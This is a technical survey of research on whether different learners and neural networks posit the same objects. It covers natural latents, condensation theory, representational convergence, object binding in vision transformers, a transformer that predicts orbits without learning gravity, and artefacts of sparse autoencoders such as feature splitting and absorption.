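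The translation doesn't work in reverse. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only 0.94 of them, so it doesn't mediate between the batches. The bias mediates perfectly, but neither batch determines it exactly. However large the batches are, adding the second to the first narrows the estimate by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. The bias is therefore only an approximate natural latent, and rounding it to make it easier to recover leaves more of the information the batches share unexplained.

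Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a noisy latent of this kind is nearly natural, some exactly computable variable is comparably close to natural. Their original proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step that they couldn't repair, and they published a new proof in August 2026. A comment on the 2026 proof argues that the guarantee has to be about the combined error, because if the exact variable must explain the connection between the parts at least as well as the noisy one does, no fixed multiple of the original error is always enough.

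### What the theorem leaves open

A learner can satisfy the theorem while merging objects. Suppose B has one variable that records the velocities of both the ball and the box. The ball's velocity is a function of that variable, as the theorem requires, but B has no separate variable for the ball. If B's latent also had to be natural over the ball's patches, it couldn't include the box's velocity, because that can't be determined from the ball's patches.

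A simplicity penalty might push learners toward natural latents. Every mediator contains at least the information in the natural latent, so the natural latent is the smallest mediator. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to use it for this reason, though this is a side point that they don't prove. The argument gives learners a stronger reason to leave out useless detail than to represent objects separately, because, as with Brady and colleagues' capacity penalty, two velocities take the same number of bits whether or not they share a variable.

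Many scenes have no exact natural latent. An exact natural latent over two parts requires some feature of one part to always equal some feature of the other, and the parts must be independent once we know that feature. Two noisy readings of the same brightness have no exact natural latent, because no feature of one exactly matches a feature of the other.

The theorem also assumes that the learners make identical predictions, which real learners never do. Wentworth and Lorell raised this problem themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). For example, imagine two screens that each show a random pattern of 1,000 black or white pixels. Learner A believes the patterns are always unrelated. Learner B believes they are unrelated in 99% of scenes, but that in the other 1% both screens copy a hidden source. If copying never happens, B's belief lengthens its description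 of the data by only 0.0145 bits per scene, so it would take a lot of data to correct. Yet B's natural latent, "the hidden source's pattern, if any", contains about 10 bits on average, while A's is a constant. B therefore posits an object that A does not, even though their predictions barely differ.

A later theorem helps with part of this problem. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* shows that a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of distributions is also natural over each distribution in the mixture. The researchers wanted to know what makes a property the same across different objects, such as redness, which seems natural over the parts of a red marker and over the parts of a red car.

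### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* changes what the learner minimises. Demski explains the idea with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep reference notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimise the total amount of text fetched. Material that two answers share therefore belongs in its own notebook, tagged with both questions. If the clerks copied it into two notebooks, they would sometimes fetch it twice, and if they put everything in one notebook, they would always fetch too much.

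Demski contrasts condensation, which forms separate pieces like the droplets in the physical process, with compression, which packs everything into one dense mass because it counts only the total length.

Let $Y_S$ be the notebook whose tags are the set of questions $S$, and let $X_Q$ be the answers to the visitor's questions $Q$. Then

$$\text{cost}(Q) = \sum_{S\,\text{overlapping}\,Q} H\big(Y_S \mid \text{every } Y_T \text{ with } T \supsetneq S\big) \;\ge\; H(X_Q).$$

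The size of each notebook is conditional, counting only the information it adds to the notebooks that have all of its tags and more. The clerk who fetches it also fetches those notebooks, so it needn't repeat what they contain. For example, a notebook on fluid mechanics can take differential equations for granted if one of those notebooks covers them. For any set of questions, the total size of the notebooks fetched can't be less than the information in the answers. An arrangement that reaches this minimum for every set of questions is a perfect condensation.

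*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through an example with three words. A coin flip picks the topic, animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal probability. The text contains 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table shows the bits fetched under Kirchner's three arrangements and with a single compressed notebook.

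| Arrangement | One word | Two words | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each whole word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Shared topic notebook, one further bit per word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic notebook for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The single notebook compresses the text perfectly, but answering a question about one word requires reading twice the minimum number of bits. Only the arrangement with a shared topic notebook reaches the minimum in every case. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that any excess bits come from two sources. One is overlap between notebooks that the hierarchy of tags doesn't account for, such as the topic bit repeated in two separate words. The other is information that can't be determined from the answers, such as the other two words in the single notebook.

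Eisenstat proved that good condensations must correspond. Suppose two learners have perfect condensations of the same answers. For any set of questions $S$, the notebooks whose tags include all of $S$ in one learner's condensation together determine the contents of all such notebooks in the other's, and vice versa. The learners may still distribute this material differently between more general and more specific notebooks. If the condensations are good but not perfect, some information can leak into neighbouring notebooks, and the theorem limits how much.

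The theorem settles the case of the ball and the matching box if the questions are "What colour is the ball?" and "What colour is the box?". Learner A can answer either question with one bit. Learner B needs both bits to find the box's colour, so B's variable for matching is worse for answering these questions, although it was just as good for compression.

Condensation is perfect only if each notebook's contents can be recovered from the answer to any single question listed on its tags, which is the redundancy condition again. A natural latent puts everything the parts share into one variable, whereas condensation allows several levels. One notebook could hold the lighting of the whole scene, another the motion of the ball, and another the colour of the ball's stripe.

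### Dice, trees and random walks

A single observation rarely reveals a latent variable exactly. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, therefore relaxes the condition to require only that a latent be recoverable from enough of the observations it contributes to. In his example, someone draws dice with unknown biases from a bag. Each observation is the sum of two dice, and each die takes part in many observations. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums together reveal every bias, so two learners who explain them efficiently should posit the same dice.

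This works only if no two dice take part in nearly the same observations. Two dice that are always thrown together are hard to tell apart, as were the robot arm and ball that always moved together in Klepach and colleagues' videos.

Eisenstat calls a set of latents well-separated if it avoids this problem, and describes, without giving proofs, how two learners' latents should correspond. If both sets are well-separated, their latents should match one to one. If only one set is well-separated, each of its latents should match a group of the other learner's latents, as would happen if the other learner had split the objects. If neither set is well-separated, a small set of one learner's latents should still determine each of the other's.

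The relaxed theory does not yet cover a small tree with a big branch. One latent might give the tree's rough position and shape, and smaller ones the shape of each branch. If the tree is much larger than any branch, we can recover its shape without looking at a given branch, so the latents separate cleanly. They don't separate cleanly if a small tree has a big branch, because we need to see the branch to know the shape of the tree. Eisenstat hopes to extend the theory to such cases.

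A random walk, in which a point moves one step up or down at each moment, has no natural scale. One learner might summarise it by its position halfway through, then at the quarter points, and so on, while another uses slightly different moments. No variable in one summary exactly matches a variable in the other, but each variable can be roughly determined from a few variables in the other summary. Eisenstat asks whether we can expect any closer match than this.

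### Who chooses the questions?

The agreement depends on the learners having the same questions. If they want to know the ball's colour and whether the box matches it, the result of the earlier example reverses, and learner B's variables are the perfect condensation. If they want to know all three facts, no perfect condensation exists. Any two of the answers are independent, so nothing can go in a shared notebook, and three separate notebooks use 3 bits although the three answers together contain only 2. Demski acknowledges that for some data even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

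Natural latents also depend on how we divide the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners can agree on some division, but they argue that agreeing on two parts is enough, even if the learners disagree about everything else. Learners who want to communicate can also look for parts over which natural latents exist and use words for those latents. This reply is reasonable for temperature or the motion of a ball, where almost any division into patches gives the same answer, but it is weaker when people care about something that only a particular division reveals.

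Ownership is such a case. No patch of a ball shows whose ball it is, so "Ana's ball" is not natural over the ball's patches. It might be natural over other parts of the world, such as what Ana says about the ball and what her brother does when she asks for it back. A robot that has only watched balls roll would then have no counterpart for the concept, however well it predicted their motion.

Condensation represents human interests explicitly, as the list of questions. Someone carrying a potted tree and someone raking its leaves have different questions and may rightly have different notebooks. According to Demski, Eisenstat wants a theory of concepts that different minds share, without supposing that one representation is correct for everyone. Demski adds that the mathematics nevertheless picks out a correct set of latents once the questions are fixed.

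Demski also doubts condensation as a model of thought because it counts only the text fetched, not the work of reading it. The rule that visitors ask several questions at once also looks artificial, but the theory needs it. With one question at a time, storing each word whole means fetching 2 bits, the same as with the shared topic notebook, so the learner has no reason to posit a topic. Counting shelf space as well as text fetched would restore that reason, and Demski suggests studying the trade-off between the two.

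The version of condensation that uses actual strings of bits has a more technical flaw. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s. Each bit contains only 0.88 bits of information, but a notebook for a single bit can't be shorter than one bit. Recording the 70% therefore doesn't shorten the notebooks, so the theory misses an obvious hidden variable. A possible fix is to have the most general notebook define probabilities and to score the other notebooks using those probabilities.

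One reader of Demski's essay objected that such mathematical theories prove little without doubtful assumptions and ignore how much computation is needed. The reply in the discussion was that condensation at least shows that, under stated conditions, different minds would organise the same problem in similar ways, and that it gives researchers a framework for proving more.

### Do trained networks agree?

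Kirchner calculated condensation costs for real language models. The method takes features from a model's activations, finds which word positions each feature carries information about, and files it under those positions. One source of features is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations with a few active features at a time. Its features achieved 86% of the possible saving in artificial data with seven planted concepts, and they also did best on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, did better on a task where the shared fact was which of 50 words had come first. The autoencoder had split that one 50-way choice into many yes-or-no features, each for a single word.

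On random passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner concludes only that such text has no shared concepts tied to fixed word positions, the parts Kirchner chose. The experiments don't test Eisenstat's theorem, which would require checking whether two good condensations agree. Kirchner proposes training two autoencoders from different random starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025) had made a related comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, finding that only about 30% of the features in a large autoencoder trained on the language model Llama 3 8B reappeared with a different random start. This is evidence against treating individual features as the model's true concepts, but not against the theorem, because nobody had shown that either set of features was a good condensation.

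Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim that networks converge, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compared networks by checking whether items that are neighbours in one network's representation are also neighbours in the other's. Among 78 image networks, the more capable ones had more similar representations. Better language models, given captions, also had representations more similar to those of image networks given the matching pictures.

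Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to learn similar representations. One is that deep networks tend to find simple fits even without an explicit penalty, and larger networks do so more strongly, which leaves fewer solutions for them to reach. The others are that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, and that larger networks are better able to find the best solution. The simplicity argument works only if the simplest solutions resemble one another, and the ball and the matching box show that they need not.

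The agreement between language and image networks was also modest, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is due to noise or a real difference.

Later tests have given mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's document vectors into another's without training on matched pairs. At best, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction. Such translation would be very hard unless the models arranged documents in similar ways. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks wider or deeper can inflate common similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of representations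 disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper contrast between networks that draw the same pictures using different internal representations. People had evolved one set of networks on a website by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked, and the researchers trained another set by the standard method to reproduce those pictures. In the evolved network for a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, while changes to the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't follow its parts. The trained network only had to draw one fixed skull, so its data contained no evidence that a mouth moves. The result is a good example of networks performing equally well without sharing an ontology, though it is weaker evidence about networks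 that learn from video.

Two networks could agree perfectly about neighbours and still posit different objects. If one network stores the heights of two balls and another stores the sum and difference of those heights, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the distance between any two scenes is the same in both. All the neighbours therefore agree, but only the first network has a variable for each ball. The evidence for convergence so far suggests that translation between networks is often possible, but it gives little indication of whether they posit the same objects.

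### Finding a counterpart for a word

Researchers trying to make AI systems follow human intentions care about this question because an instruction such as "Don't knock over the box" requires the system's world model to contain something that corresponds to the box. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* describes two uses for such a correspondence. People could inspect a system for safety in terms of its own concepts, or find the part that works like a goal and replace it with a goal stated in concepts the system already has.

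Natural latents would make this translation easier for some words than for others. If "the box's position" names a natural latent over several views of the box, then any model that fully explains what those views share must contain the position in some form, even if the model has merged the box with the ball. Wentworth and Lorell say that people would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. An instruction about an object would also need a variable that the model's predictions depend on, and a position that can be extracted from the model's activations may not be one. V-JEPA 2's encoder kept a record of the ball inside a closed box, but the model's predictions depended little on that record.

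## Do networks without slots represent objects?

Large vision networks without slots represent objects to some extent, even though their training doesn't penalise each extra object. They store information about which parts of an image belong together, but this information is weaker for large objects and for objects of the same kind. A network can also predict well without representing the entities people would use to explain the data. One network predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly but showed no sign of having learned the law of gravity. It is harder to tell what a network represents because a common tool for looking inside networks has its own simplicity penalty, which can split or merge features.

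### Do two patches belong together?

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of patches and represents each patch by a vector. It updates the vectors through a series of layers, in which every patch can take in information from the others. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the vectors record which patches share an object. Their probe takes the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches and computes

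$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training on labelled images sets the matrix $W$ and the number $b$. The probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, so it can detect whether they agree. A probe that only added the features up did worse.

Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table gives the probe's best accuracy for four large networks, none of which were trained on outlines of objects.

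| Network | Training task | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

The probe could have done well by recognising categories, so Li and colleagues also tried an image with two identical red cars, a third red car and a red boat. The probe could tell the cars apart in DINOv2's middle layers, but in later layers it increasingly treated them all as one object.

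To find out whether DINOv2 uses this information, the researchers isolated the part of each vector that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches. A segmentation system built on the network then outlined individual objects less accurately, and its overlap score fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The network also did worse at its own training task. When the researchers instead gave every patch of an object the correct shared signal, the score rose to 37.0%. These results suggest that the network benefits from information about which patches belong together. However, this interpretation depends on the probe separating that information cleanly from everything else in the vectors, and the shuffle may have damaged other features too.

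### Large objects and similar neighbours

A high average accuracy can hide systematic errors, because two random patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer changes with the distance $d$ between two patches of one object. The probability of "same object" roughly followed

$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

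For DINOv3, a newer version of the network, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43 on everyday photographs. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The exact numbers depend on the probe, but all three kinds of probe showed the decline.

Large objects contain more pairs of patches that are far apart, so the probe is more likely to split them. On another dataset, it correctly linked 97.5% of pairs within objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% within objects of 64 or more. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points less accurate at telling two objects apart when they shared a class, about twice the gap that a simple measure of visual similarity produced. In the terms used for slot networks, the probe tends to split large objects and merge similar ones, even though no one has set a number of slots.

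Some of the grouping comes from following edges. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) made images of two identical blobs side by side, so colour and shape couldn't distinguish them. A probe on DINOv2 classified 98.7% of pairs correctly. Rotating or rearranging the patches broke up the outlines and lowered accuracy to at most 87.2%. Accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points in all seven networks they tested. Part of the drop may have come from training the probe on intact images and testing it on scrambled ones. But the researchers also found components in the early layers that respond to continuous curves, and disabling five of them often hurt the probe more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones.

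### Telling two zebras apart

*Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of whether networks separate individuals. It compared pairs of patches from one zebra with pairs from two zebras in the same photograph, matching the two kinds of pair for the distance and direction between patches. Without this matching, distance alone distinguished them with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

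They looked for the information in attention heads, which move information between patches. Each head gives every patch a query, a key and a value. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the second patch's value the first receives. Across eight networks, comparisons of the patches' ordinary vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63 on the matched test, while comparisons based on queries, keys and attention scored up to 0.81. The values better recorded what kind of thing a patch showed.

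In the best heads, patches of one animal tend to draw information from the same region of the image, even when they look different. The average location of that region distinguished parts of one person from parts of another with a score of 0.935. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a scene, each copy had its own region, and moving a copy moved its region.

In 215 scenes with several people, the researchers then took a patch on one person and replaced the part of its query that selects a region with the same part from a second person's patch. The head's attention shifted to the second person, while an equally large random change mostly left it where it was. However, heads in later layers still favoured the first person, so the edit didn't reassign the patch throughout the network. It therefore doesn't amount to changing one object in the model and leaving the rest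 alone.

The results for MAE differ across these studies. Li and colleagues' probe barely beat the baseline on it, and Singal's was close to chance. Yet Tartaglini and Lepori's probe reached 99.0% on the blobs, and one of MAE's attention heads had the highest score across all eight networks in one of Sabri and colleagues' zebra-style tests. The studies used networks of different sizes and different images, so the results can all be right. A failed probe is weak evidence that a network doesn't represent objects, because the information may be somewhere that wasn't probed.

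### Slots and segmentation models

Adding slots may not help much if a network already groups patches. *Lost in the Slots* (Dev, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compared Li and colleagues' probe with the groups that three slot systems made from similar features. The table shows how often each was right about whether two patches belonged to the same object.

| Source of the groups | Large objects | Medium objects | Small objects |
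|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on patch vectors | 71.1% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| FT-DINO slots | 75.4% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| DINOSAUR slots | 68.3% | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| GLASS slots | 69.0% | 67.2% | 62.1% |

The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled objects and the slot systems did not. Even so, the probe did worst on large objects, as Singal's results would predict, and only at that size did a slot system beat it.

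Dev and colleagues also connected the features to language models and asked questions about photographs. On a test of compositional questions, one language model answered 63.1% correctly with patch vectors and about 57% with slots. Raising the number of slots from 7 to 144 didn't close the gap on other tests. They then kept FT-DINO's masks but replaced each slot with a plain average of the patch vectors inside its mask. This recovered most of the lost performance on one broad benchmark, but little on a test of whether named objects were present. At least some of the loss therefore comes from how slots encode an object, even when its mask is right.

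The patch vectors were also imperfect. When the researchers blacked out everything in the image that a question didn't mention, one model's accuracy on the object-presence test rose from 78.7% to 81.9%. In further tests, they traced much of the interference from irrelevant objects to the language model, which didn't reliably filter them out of the vectors it received.

Segmentation models, which learn from outlines of objects, beat slot systems by a wider margin. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested two of them, HQES and Segment Anything, on MOVi-E, a dataset of crowded synthetic scenes. Neither had been trained on such scenes. Mean best overlap was 63.8% for HQES and 69.7% for Segment Anything, compared with 29.9% for the best of three slot systems. HQES was trained on only about 151,000 images.

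The researchers conclude that separating objects is largely a solved problem and that the field should stop insisting on learning without labels. That is good advice for anyone who needs outlines of objects, but their result doesn't show that simplicity leads to the right objects, because human annotators had already decided what to outline.

Even with good outlines, a system must also choose which one to classify. One test used HQES to cut out birds in a dataset where they often appear against misleading backgrounds. A classifier's accuracy on the hardest group rose from 83.6% to 96.0% when the correct answer was used to pick the outline, and to 86.8% when it was not.

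### Planets without gravity

A network can predict very accurately without representing the expected entities. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in unseen systems. In Newton's account, a planet's motion depends on a state made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and a force acts between the planet and its sun. The researchers asked whether the network represented the systems this way.

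The "inductive bias probe" tests how the network generalises. It trains the network further on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the Newtonian state, then compares the network's answers on new inputs. A network that had learned that state should treat two orbits alike when their states are similar and differently when they aren't, but this network did neither reliably.

They also trained it further to predict the force on each planet, whose size is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$ for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

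$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true state. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb instead of one law.

The probe can also detect splitting and merging of whole states. For the board game Othello, the researchers gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1 and trained networks on a few examples. A network has split a state if it gives different answers for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and it has merged states if it too often gives the same answer for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for keeping identical boards together and 0.62 for keeping different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.84 on the second measure, so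 learning to predict moves made merging worse.

The networks were especially likely to merge boards that allowed the same next moves. This makes sense for a network trained to predict one move at a time, since those boards require the same prediction. But boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so a perfect player can't always ignore the difference. The probe shows which distinctions a network carries over to new tasks, but the network may also store others that it doesn't use in those tasks.

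### Two positions or a hundred

Later work shows that small design changes can make the force appear. In the original network, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own vector, so neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead fed in the coordinates directly and added noise to them during training so that the network became robust to its own small errors.

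These changes improved the predictions, but the network still didn't represent force precisely. Instead, probes could read the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse from its activations almost perfectly. This resembles Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, which came before Newton explained them. Force appeared in the activations only when the researchers limited the network to the two most recent positions.

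| Positions available | Fit of probes for force ($R^2$) | Fit of probes for the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Newton's law explains why two positions are enough. If $r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $a_t$ the acceleration due to gravity, then for short steps

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a_t.$$

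The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends its path towards the sun. A network given two positions can predict the next one well by computing the acceleration. If it is given a hundred noisy positions, fitting an ellipse works better because it averages out the noise.

The network with the longer memory made smaller errors, so choosing the more accurate one would have favoured ellipses. Limiting memory is a kind of simplicity penalty, but it restricts which inputs the law can use and doesn't count entities. Preferring the law of force is useful if the network must handle something new, such as a passing star, which would distort the ellipse but leave the law unchanged.

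The result doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The new data had one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the size of the force depended only on distance. Liu and colleagues also looked for the force with linear probes, which can find a quantity the network wouldn't use when learning a new task.

### A penalty in the reading tool

A probe can find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by learning a list of features from a network's activations, without labels. It is a small network that converts an activation $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from them. Each number, or latent, has its own direction, and the reconstruction $\hat h$ adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their values. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*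 (2026) uses the standard objective,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|h_n-\hat h_n\|^2 + \lambda\|z_n\|_1,$$

where $\|z_n\|_1$ is the sum of the latents' sizes for the $n$th activation. A larger $\lambda$ means fewer or weaker active latents and a less accurate reconstruction.

This simplicity penalty is part of the tool and doesn't affect the network under study. It applies only to latents that are active on a given input, so a longer list of latents doesn't in itself increase the penalty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, stresses that the researcher chooses the length of the list, and that it isn't an estimate of how many features the network has. The number of slots is similar in this respect. Some newer designs, such as TopK, set the number of active latents directly, because the standard penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should stay active.

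With a longer list of features, an autoencoder often replaces one feature with several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares autoencoders of different sizes and finds that larger ones contain both new features and finer versions of features in the smaller ones. It concludes that making autoencoders larger is unlikely to produce one correct set of units for every purpose.

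Splitting can happen even when the true number of features is obvious. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes artificial activations drawn from two round clouds of points. The ideal autoencoder would have one latent for each cloud, but an autoencoder with enough randomly chosen latents achieves a lower total loss for any $\lambda$ and any amount of data. The extra latents presumably describe where points lie within each cloud, much as extra components in a mixture model describe small errors in its template.

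### "Starts with L", except for "lion"

The penalty can also let a specific feature absorb part of a general one. Suppose a language model has a direction $g$ for "starts with L" and a direction $s$ for "lion", at right angles and both of length 1. Its activation for "lamp" is $g$, and its activation for "lion" is $g+s$. An autoencoder with two latents can rebuild both activations exactly in at least two ways.

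| Directions of the two latents | Values for "lamp" | Values for "lion" | Sum of values for "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ and $s$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| $g$ and $(g+s)/\sqrt2$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second version has the smaller penalty, so training favours it. A researcher would then find a latent that is active for words starting with L, except for "lion", and might conclude that the model doesn't represent that "lion" starts with L. The model's activation still contains $g$, and only the autoencoder's description of that activation has changed. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) proves that when a specific feature always occurs with a general one, absorption keeps the reconstruction perfect and lowers the penalty.

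An autoencoder with too few latents makes a different mistake by mixing features in a single latent, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) attributes to the reconstruction error. Suppose there is only one latent and "lamp" and "lion" are equally common. If the latent has direction $g$, it reconstructs "lamp" exactly but misses $s$ in "lion", for an average squared error of 0.5. The best single direction is about $g+0.62s$, which lowers the average error to 0.19 but gets both words slightly wrong.

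Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't necessarily remove the mixing. In one of the paper's tests, where features tended not to occur together, the mixing remained under a stronger penalty. An autoencoder with enough latents recovered the true features in these artificial data. But the number of features in a real network is unknown, and adding latents creates more opportunities for splitting and absorption.

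### Choosing the length of the list by counting bits

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde et al., 2024) proposes making this choice by description length. Its MDL-SAEs treat an autoencoder as a code for sending activations. The sender must state which latents are active and their values, and both sender and receiver need the list of directions. Naming each latent takes more bits when the list is longer, and the usual penalty doesn't account for this. In a test on handwritten digits, the shortest description used features for strokes instead of for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

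For example, naming 32 active latents out of 4,096 takes about 266 bits, while naming 32 out of 65,536 takes about 394. The larger set is worthwhile only if it describes activations more accurately or with fewer latents. If 20 of the 65,536 are enough, naming them takes about 259 bits, and there are 12 fewer values to send.

Counting bits can limit splitting in this way, but it doesn't prevent absorption. The two descriptions of "lamp" and "lion" contain the same information, so an ideal code for recording which latents are active is equally long for both descriptions. A simpler code that treats each latent separately is slightly shorter with absorption. If 5% of words start with L and 0.5% are "lion", recording whether the general latent is active takes an average of 0.286 bits per word in the faithful description and 0.265 in the absorbed one.

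Since 2024, description length seems to have been more useful for comparing kinds of autoencoder than for setting their size. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses it to compare standard autoencoders with ones whose latents come in small blocks, so that a single concept can cover several directions. On DINOv3 activations, at one chosen error level, the blocks gave shorter descriptions at every list length and sparsity level tested. Blocks of two to four directions worked best. This suggests that standard autoencoders often split one visual concept among several latents. But the comparison depends on how much error is allowed, as did the number of regions in Mobahi and colleagues' photographs.

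### Separating the model from the tool

Paulo and Belrose found that many of an autoencoder's features change with its random start. The features that change are poor candidates for the model's ontology. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measures how closely features match between random starts for autoencoders trained on a small language model's activations. In one setting, TopK autoencoders rebuilt the activations more accurately than standard ones but scored lower for stability (0.78 versus 0.82 out of 1), so a better fit doesn't guarantee more stable features.

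Features that recur across runs can still be artefacts, because every run has the same penalty. The researchers who studied the two clouds also found that a real language model's feature for a name's position split into several parts, and that these parts were more similar across runs than expected by chance. Absorption should also recur, because the penalty that causes it is the same in every run. A perfect reconstruction doesn't rule out artefacts either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that several sparse codes can describe one activation equally well, even when the directions are fixed. For instance, if the list of directions contains $g$, $s$ and $(g+s)/\sqrt2$, "lion" has both of the descriptions in the earlier example.

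Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can rule out the possibility that the structure comes from the images or the probe alone. Sabri and colleagues found that their signal for separating individuals fell close to chance in an untrained network. To check that the model uses the information, researchers also need to change that information and observe the result.

Researchers could remove $g$ from the activation for "lion" and ask the model for the word's first letter. They would also need to remove an equally large component in a random direction as a control, and repeat both tests with "lamp". If removing $g$ disrupts the answer for both words and the control disrupts neither, the model uses one general feature for both, and the gap at "lion" comes from the autoencoder.
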